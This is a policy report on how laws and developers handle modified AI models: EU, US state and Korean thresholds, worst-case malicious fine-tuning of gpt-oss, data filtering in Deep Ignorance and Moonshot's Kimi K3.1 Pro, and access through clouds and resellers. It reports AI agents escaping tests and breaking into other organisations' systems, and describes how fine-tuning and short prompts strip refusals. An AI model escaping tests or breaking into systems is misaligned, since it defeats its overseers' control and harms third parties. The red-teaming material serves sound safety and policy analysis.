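The Commission could still argue that a small modification had changed a model significantly, since it calls the one-third figure only an indicator. It expressly allows exceptions to the 10^23 threshold, in both directions, for models whose abilities don't match their training compute, but it mentions no such exception for modifiers. The guidelines aren't binding on companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

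### What open-source developers still have to do

Under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), developers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. The developer of an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has the same duties as the developer of a closed model trained with the same compute, unless it can persuade the Commission that its model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes it has.

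To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must allow anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. In the European Commission's view, a licence fails if it limits the model to research or requires large companies to get separate permission. Charging for access also disqualifies a model, as does offering it only on a website with paid advertisements. Developers may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

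Fine-tuners can use the original developer's safety restrictions as a guide, but the exemptions don't require them to run any tests. Under Article 111(3), providers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated modified models directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If the fine-tuning used less than that, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that the modified model did not cause critical harm. This would have made someone responsible for the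 risk from small modifications, but open-weight developers would have had to answer for changes they couldn't see or stop.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 1047 its stricter predecessor. SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the risks that count as catastrophic, including 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in damage, and expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

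SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun training one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and it has further duties. The model in the worked example was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is too few for the law to apply to either its developer or the company that fine-tuned it.

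The law is less clear when someone fine-tunes a model that is already above 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Read literally, this could make a startup a frontier developer after it spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning, because the resulting model took more than 10^26 operations to train and the startup did the last part of the training. A narrower reading is that only the company responsible for the main training run "trained" the model. This reading fits a law about the most advanced developers better, but it leaves the startup's version without a responsible developer. Even on the literal reading, the startup would have the duties of a large developer only if its revenue was high enough.

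New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, uses much the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The threshold is again 10^26 operations. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier ones for large developers.

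The amendments narrowed the law and lowered its penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Mondaq reported that the version Hochul first signed also covered some models of "similar or equivalent capabilities" that cost more than $5 million in computing. That would have reached some capable models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

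The New York law can apply to foreign companies. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, including a French or Chinese developer's model that people use there. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on nationality either, though the state might struggle to enforce a penalty against a company with no staff or assets in the country.

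New York's RAISE Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a class of their own, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, so companies that only host or use a model have no separate duties under it. Hochul's approval memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of its own knowledge. The original developer may therefore have to report harm from a version it has never seen, while the modifier, which knows more, may have no duty to report.

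New York could still address this through regulation. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The table compares the three laws in force or about to take effect.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
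| Computing threshold | 10^23 FLOP for basic duties, 10^25 for systemic risk | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Foreign developer | Covered if the model reaches the EU market | Not excluded by the definition | Covered if the model operates in New York |
| Small fine-tuner | Normally not covered below one third of the original computing | Unclear if the original model is above 10^26 | Probably not covered |
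| Host of an unaltered model | No duties under the model rules | Not covered unless it trained the model | Not covered unless it trained the model |

Illinois has taken up the subject as well, in SB 315.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, reaches further down the supply chain. It covers companies that offer products using AI developed by others, as well as companies that develop AI. It also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea (Article 4), so a foreign company could have duties even if it has never trained a model. Foreign companies above certain revenue or usage thresholds must appoint a representative in Korea (Article 36).

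The Act's duties to identify and reduce safety risks, in Article 32, apply only when the total computing used in training reaches a threshold set by decree. A foreign company offering a lightly modified model in Korea could therefore have to tell users that they are dealing with AI but be exempt from the safety duties if the model is below that threshold. As in the EU, the law doesn't cover a modified model that affects only other countries.

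### Enforcement to December 2026

The Commission enforces the EU's model rules through its AI Office, and its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92) and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that these powers cover providers of general-purpose models, not deployers of high-risk systems. An order to withdraw a model also does little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

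The duties bind companies whether or not they have made voluntary promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still comply with the Act. Companies that haven't signed the code must show by other means that they meet the Act's requirements, and the European Commission warned that they may receive more requests for information. Commission staff also monitor Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026).

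The AI Office prefers to hold technical discussions with providers before using its formal powers, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions the "first tool of choice". The office nonetheless sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since his firm represents model providers in the EU.

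Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq reported that others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, so it is unknown whether any had modified another company's model.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the European Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The questions concerned incidents in which the companies' AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press and still wanted to know how many there had been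 and which had affected Europe. If the Commission struggles to follow incidents at two large companies that report to it, it is unlikely to notice the actions of a small fine-tuner that does not report.

The Commission may not have legal power over these incidents, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers have contested whether the Act covers such testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also argue that current rules don't apply to the testing phase. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will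 protect Europeans*.

The critics have a good argument from the wording of Article 2(8) when a model is still unreleased. But the article's exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking another company's servers is no longer in a closed test. The Commission's case would also be much stronger for a model already on sale in Europe, because the exclusion covers only activity before a model goes on sale there.

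By mid-October, the Commission had made no finding of a breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Virkkunen said in November that investigations were possible. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament were still urging EU leaders later that month to follow the information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines.

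The Commission is preparing for long cases with draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Staffing may constrain the AI Office more than the time limit does. The office employs about 125 people, which Benifei told AFP was nowhere near enough.

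### Is computing power the right measure?

All these laws use training compute to decide which developers to focus on. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but argues that it is the most suitable measure available. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

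Developers can also work out how much compute a large training run will use before they start, because they have to reserve chips and plan budgets. They can therefore tell whether they will cross a threshold and notify the authorities before training ends. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and the result may depend on who runs the test and how. A legal duty based on such a result would leave small companies unsure whether it applied to them.

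The objection to the one-third threshold is that a model's capabilities can rise with very little extra computing. The low-compute enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would fall far below the threshold, and those that involve no training would count as zero. The Commission also tells developers not to count the computing used to train a larger model from which they distil a smaller one, so the smaller model can have a modest total even though it learned from a model that took far more computing to train.

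Removing safeguards is a harder problem for the one-third rule because it can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Fine-tuning of the kind Qi and colleagues tried could significantly change a model's systemic risk, which is one of the Commission's grounds for treating a modifier as a provider. But that fine-tuning would fall far below the one-third threshold the Commission uses as an indicator of significant change.

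If the threshold were lowered enough to catch these changes, a school that fine-tuned a powerful model into a tutor could become responsible for evaluating its potential for biological weapons, as could thousands of other harmless users. Someone who removed the refusals in order to build a weapon would not notify the Commission at any threshold. The case for compute thresholds is therefore strongest for new models, where a few large companies do the expensive training. The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether anyone should test it again.

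The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can also change the thresholds or add other measures, such as scores on standard tests. But it can designate only a model it knows about, and it depends heavily on what companies report. The open letter that Uuk described asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports, including the compute figures.

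The original developer could do some of this work instead. If a company expects others to fine-tune its model, it can fine-tune the model itself before release, using a small budget and deliberately harmful data, and measure what the altered model can do.

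## 2025–2026: testing a model as a third party could alter it

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI used a large budget to try to build the most dangerous version of the model, then measured what that version could do. It did so because few of the people who alter a published model have any duty to test it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, called malicious fine-tuning.

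Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. That rate describes the published model and is a poor guide to a copy whose owner has trained the refusals away. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests has long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release, and human experts score about 20% on it. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts.

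### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues had to decide who the attacker was before they could imitate one. They assumed someone with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker also had good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. They assumed that the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. (Someone who could would have little use for gpt-oss.)

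The team used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which made this attacker stronger in one respect than most real ones. They worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models and covered biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, because they thought the model was too far from a dangerous level for some extra fine-tuning to matter.

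The first step was to remove the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions. As in the 2023 experiments, removing refusals did little damage to the model's other capabilities.

The team then tried to make the model more capable. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser better, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing raised scores on biology tests. They also gave it public and internal biology questions, and laboratory protocols containing errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for it to find. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would have, so the results probably overstate what a novice could do alone.

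For cybersecurity, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools. It could browse the web, but the team blocked sites that published solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of the training data and used them for the final test.

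### Biology and cybersecurity results

The researchers compared the altered model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold in both fields. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
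|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |

The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on these, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

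Malicious fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's scores on the professional cybersecurity challenges by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. The team also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together. No model completed any of them without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much with cybersecurity, because the original gpt-oss never refused those tasks and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from weak general skills. It misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such skills, so a little more training on hacking puzzles made little difference.

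Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional set with 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The altered model mostly performed below o3, which was below the company's danger threshold. Existing open models were nearly as capable in biology. The team concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available to the public. It left the final judgement of risk to OpenAI's wider review, which also considers safeguards and the ways an attack might happen.

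### What the test left open

The team didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models. This strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little risk, because the other models would probably have scored higher after the same fine-tuning, making the risk added by gpt-oss even smaller. But it also means that nobody learned how dangerous those models could become, even though their weights were already public.

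Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing each release with what is already available. Several releases could each add a little and together carry open models past a dangerous level, without any single release looking like the cause. They therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly does this, but it depends on the company having judged o3 correctly.

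Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have underestimated the model's capabilities. A government could spend many times more than OpenAI's imagined attacker and pay specialists to write training data. The team described their own data as relatively small, and their cybersecurity data included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were also basic. An attacker could split the work among several copies of the model, or train it on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data.

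Techniques also improve after a release. The team tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, a precursor of o3, and saw no improvement. An attacker in late 2026 can use much stronger models to produce such examples, and we can't infer from the 2025 result how well that would work. Davidson and colleagues recommended the safety buffer to allow for such gains.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly either, because OpenAI described its methods only in general terms and kept the altered weights private, which was sensible given their purpose. SecureBio's involvement gives some outside confirmation of the biology results, but readers have to trust OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, on the rest.

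### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the "High" threshold if progress continued at the same pace. Worst-case testing would then give developers a reason not to release such a model, and a developer who still wanted to release one would need to make it harder to turn dangerous. One way to attempt this is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Fine-tuning can easily restore a model's willingness to answer, but it would also have to teach the model any facts it never learned.

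OpenAI had tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous biology text and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology collections. The halving seems to have made little difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, which hadn't had the same reduction, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests once the team had removed o4-mini's refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed far more. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI. They listed terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged any document containing at least two of them. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training collection. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents, and the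 team put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. The researchers tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. They had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest answer would get 46% right. In a stricter format that kept the models from comparing answer choices, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

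To attack the models, the team fine-tuned them on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers add after pre-training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of those earlier defences.

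General ability didn't drop in the team's tests, which covered common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects other than biology. But these models were weak even for their size. The team stopped training them once they had learned enough for the experiment. Removing 8% of documents might weaken a leading model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure, particularly in medicine or biology research.

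The 300-million-token attack was cheap, taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get. The question set and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This is a reasonable argument that amateurs would struggle to get the data, but a government with its own weapons scientists already has the expertise.

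The defence failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well, which shows that a model can lack knowledge of a subject and still use a text about it to answer questions.

A second defence, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Adding it stopped the model from using the supplied text. But every combination the team tried failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may not help much if the user could have found the same page unaided. This is a fair point about single facts, but a weaker one about a long project in which the model has to combine many sources.

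The failure matters because OpenAI, to simulate an attacker, both fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a browser, which accounted for much of the gain in biology. A filtered model might do well in a test without search tools and much worse in one like OpenAI's. A developer who relies on filtering would have to run the second kind of test to know.

### Moonshot cuts its model's hacking data

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI applied a related idea to cybersecurity in a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

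Moonshot compared the model with a similar version it had trained without the cuts, using an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores, which come from Moonshot alone:

| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
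| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and put it below DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have beaten. But K3.1 Pro still solves more than twice as many of the tasks as K3. K3 had scored well below the leading models in cyber tests by the British and American governments, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Moonshot is therefore claiming only that it could have released a more dangerous model, which is true.

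No outside group has verified the scores. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described the announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report, and noted that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures before the weights were released. Even with the weights, outsiders would need the internal test and the uncut version to reproduce the comparison. Still, Moonshot was unusually open in publishing both scores, since readers can also see from them how much ability remains.

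### Could fine-tuning bring the hacking skills back?

Neither Constantin nor The Indian Express reports that Moonshot tried to restore the missing skills by fine-tuning the model. The 81% is a score for the model as released, so, like a refusal rate, it doesn't measure what the model could do after a third party had altered it.

*Deep Ignorance* offers only limited support for Moonshot's approach, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before the model had learned anything. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Unless Moonshot also retrained K3 without the cyber data, K3.1 Pro still has whatever K3 learned about hacking, and the cuts only withheld further practice. Someone with the weights could supply that practice later, and the uncut version scored 90.5% from much the same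 starting point.

Hacking also differs from the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed. They suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data, but much of hacking skill is ordinary programming, which Moonshot chose to keep. Training material for hacking is also easier to find, and OpenAI's team took much of theirs from public competitions. A computer can check whether an attack worked, while checking an attempt in biology may need a laboratory.

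Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro would probably recover at least part of the missing 9.5 points, because a model that already works well in a terminal has more to gain from specialist practice. Fine-tuning on hacking challenges hardly helped gpt-oss, but mostly because that model was bad at long tasks in general. K3.1 Pro is much better at them, and Moonshot reports that it nearly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of AI coding agents. The cost of this fine-tuning is unknown, so we can't yet tell whether the cuts are worth making.

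An attacker may not need to recover anything, because 81% is already a high score. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the model refused nearly all direct requests for help with attacks but that its refusals could be bypassed almost completely. Anyone who knows how to bypass them is limited only by the model's ability.

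Moonshot could make its claim much stronger by combining its method with OpenAI's. It could fine-tune the released model on public hacking challenges at several budgets, such as $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and publish the score at each. The cuts would stop almost nobody if $1,000 of fine-tuning raised the score to 90.5%, but they would be a useful safeguard against most criminals if even $1 million left it at 83%.

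### What the result means for a release

Even a worst-case test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks. A developer that treats the result as an upper limit is assuming that no attacker within the stated budget would do better than its own staff. OpenAI could defend this assumption in 2025 because it had some of the best training methods in the world. A small company with a weaker testing team has less reason to make the same assumption.

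A responsible claim therefore has to include the attacker, the budget and the date. For gpt-oss, the claim would be roughly that in August 2025 a skilled team with a few million dollars of computing, OpenAI's methods and a web browser could not raise the model's abilities in biology or cybersecurity clearly above o3's. A government can use such a claim to decide whether to object to a release or request a test with a larger budget, but it can't conclude that the model is safe now or will be in 2028.

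The developer can repeat the test as methods improve, since it still has the original weights. If the result is bad, the developer can't recall the published copies, but it can warn people. A warning may be worthwhile for cybersecurity, where it could give software companies time to find and fix the flaws that the altered model had learned to exploit.

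## 2025–2026: access through subsidiaries, resellers and clouds

Hosted models often reach users through a cloud company, a reseller and an application, each of which deals with a different customer. Someone the developer meant to exclude may therefore get access through one of its customers, even if the developer keeps its weights private.

### From developer to end user

Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. Bedrock belongs to Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its contracts show how a developer and a cloud company can divide the work. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, so the customer accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. The table traces a Claude model through the supply chain.

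| Step | Who checks identity | Who monitors use | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Anthropic requires a usage form and can ask customers to verify who they are | Anthropic can suspend access, but AWS doesn't share stored conversations with it | Anthropic's terms, including its usage policy and list of supported regions |
| Cloud (AWS) | AWS holds the customer's account and can ask how the customer uses Bedrock | AWS runs automated detection and may review some conversations | AWS's service terms as well as Anthropic's |
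| Reseller | The reseller checks its own customers | The reseller answers for all activity under its account | Anthropic's terms, which forbid resale without its approval, and the reseller's own |
| Application company | The company checks its own users | The company can keep logs, as Anthropic recommends | Anthropic's terms and the company's own |
| End user | The user gives whatever details the application asks for | The user has no monitoring role | The application's terms; the company must also keep its users within Anthropic's |

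Other clouds may divide these jobs differently, and Bedrock may do so for other models. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, under the licences Alibaba published with the weights.

On Amazon Bedrock, a single identity check for Claude can cover a whole organisation. In October 2025, AWS began enabling most Bedrock models automatically, but customers still had to submit a one-time form to use Anthropic's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). If a company submits the form from its main management account, every account in the organisation gets access. A multinational could therefore give a foreign affiliate's account access to Claude without describing that affiliate separately.

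Responsibility for monitoring on Bedrock has changed. When Claude Fable 5 arrived there in June 2026, AWS told customers that it would keep their data and share it with model providers that required this. Anthropic required 30 days' storage and human review. By November, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that AWS stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and that its own staff may review conversations flagged by automated filters, but that it doesn't pass the stored material to the developer. For OpenAI's hosted models, AWS stores only flagged traffic. Some business customers are exempt from storage for Fable until the end of 2026.

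This arrangement keeps customers' confidential data from the developer, as many customers want. It also makes misuse harder to recognise if a buyer spreads its requests over several clouds, because each cloud company sees only the requests it receives. AWS may still warn Anthropic about a suspicious account, but Anthropic would have trouble comparing that account's conversations with those it sees elsewhere.

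The company that runs the application is closest to the users but has the weakest formal duty to monitor them. In 2025, Anthropic advised Bedrock customers to log their activity for at least 30 days to help them investigate misuse. The customer keeps the logs, and turning on logging does not give AWS or Anthropic access to the content.

Anthropic's terms allow customers to build Claude into their own products but not to resell the service without approval. The terms don't define the difference. A program that drafts contracts for law firms is clearly a product. A website that passes each question to Claude and returns the answer under its own brand is much closer to resale, though its owner could argue otherwise. Some resellers don't try to comply, and their customers never have to accept Anthropic's terms. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China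 Policy Lab, who found proxy services openly reselling Claude access for as little as a tenth of the official price.

### Limits by location and by ownership

Location limits depend on where the customer is, which a provider can judge from its internet connection, billing address or place of registration. Ownership limits depend on who owns the customer, wherever it operates. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore passes a location test that allows Singapore but fails an ownership test that excludes Chinese companies. An American company's office in Shanghai would pass that ownership test but fail a location test that excludes China.

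Location is easier to check than ownership because software can do most of the checking, although users can disguise their connections. To check ownership, someone has to find out who holds shares in the customer, then who holds shares in those shareholders, and check again when shares change hands.

Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that companies from countries Anthropic didn't serve, including China, had kept using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new rule bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of such a country, including any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered there. Since the Bedrock contract incorporates Anthropic's policy on supported regions, the rule presumably also applies to customers who buy through AWS.

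Anthropic's main reason was legal pressure on the parent company. Chinese law can require a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argued that the company's subsidiaries would find this hard to resist wherever they were. It also worried that they would use Claude to build military applications or train competing models. The argument about legal pressure is stronger for a subsidiary that takes daily instructions from Beijing or Shenzhen than for a firm in which a Chinese company is a passive investor with a 51% stake, but a provider can't easily tell from outside which kind it is dealing with.

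TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) said this was the first time a major American AI company had publicly barred customers because of foreign ownership, and that the ban could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long argued publicly for technological sanctions on China.

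OpenAI and Google control access mainly through location and rules about use. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce safeguards and detect misuse. Google offers its AI services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. Both companies explained these policies in July 2026 in response to Financial Times questions about some of their customers.

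### The Singapore subsidiaries

The newspaper reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both suppliers confirmed it. The three Chinese parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of links to China's military.

A subsidiary in Singapore is not unusual in itself. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) described the city as a hub that both sides trusted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had opened laboratories there within the previous year, and Tencent and other Chinese firms had increased their investment. The subsidiaries may well have had ordinary business reasons for wanting an AI service, and the published accounts don't establish how they used it.

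The sales were lawful because no American rule prohibited them. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains that the 1260H list restricts what the Pentagon may buy, and that firms doing business with the US government must comply with it too. The list doesn't forbid American companies to sell to the firms on it. Export controls also contained no general ban on supplying AI software to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reported that US rules did restrict a few of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but the Atlantic Council says the government had lifted its restrictions on the two Anthropic models by 1 July.

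OpenAI defended its policy by telling the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access". It also disclosed that it had suspended API access in June for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and had reported them to the US government. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI disclosed this after the newspaper contacted it. Google pointed to its ban on distillation but conceded that sophisticated users could get around geographical limits, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not respond. Alibaba was already asking a US court to remove it from the 1260H list.

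Little changed as a direct result of the report. The Alibaba suspension came before it, and neither The Next Web nor Il Sole 24 Ore describes a wider withdrawal from Chinese-owned customers. Anthropic had announced measures a week earlier to close loopholes in its own ban. But the report gave advocates of stricter export controls new material. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the government should deny Chinese companies access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in.

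The June suspension partly supports OpenAI's claim that it can supervise such customers. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity and could stop it, but by then the users may already have collected the answers they wanted. Anthropic's stricter rule works only if Anthropic can recognise the customer, and the company believes that Alibaba reached Claude through thousands of false accounts.

### A comparison with the spyware trade

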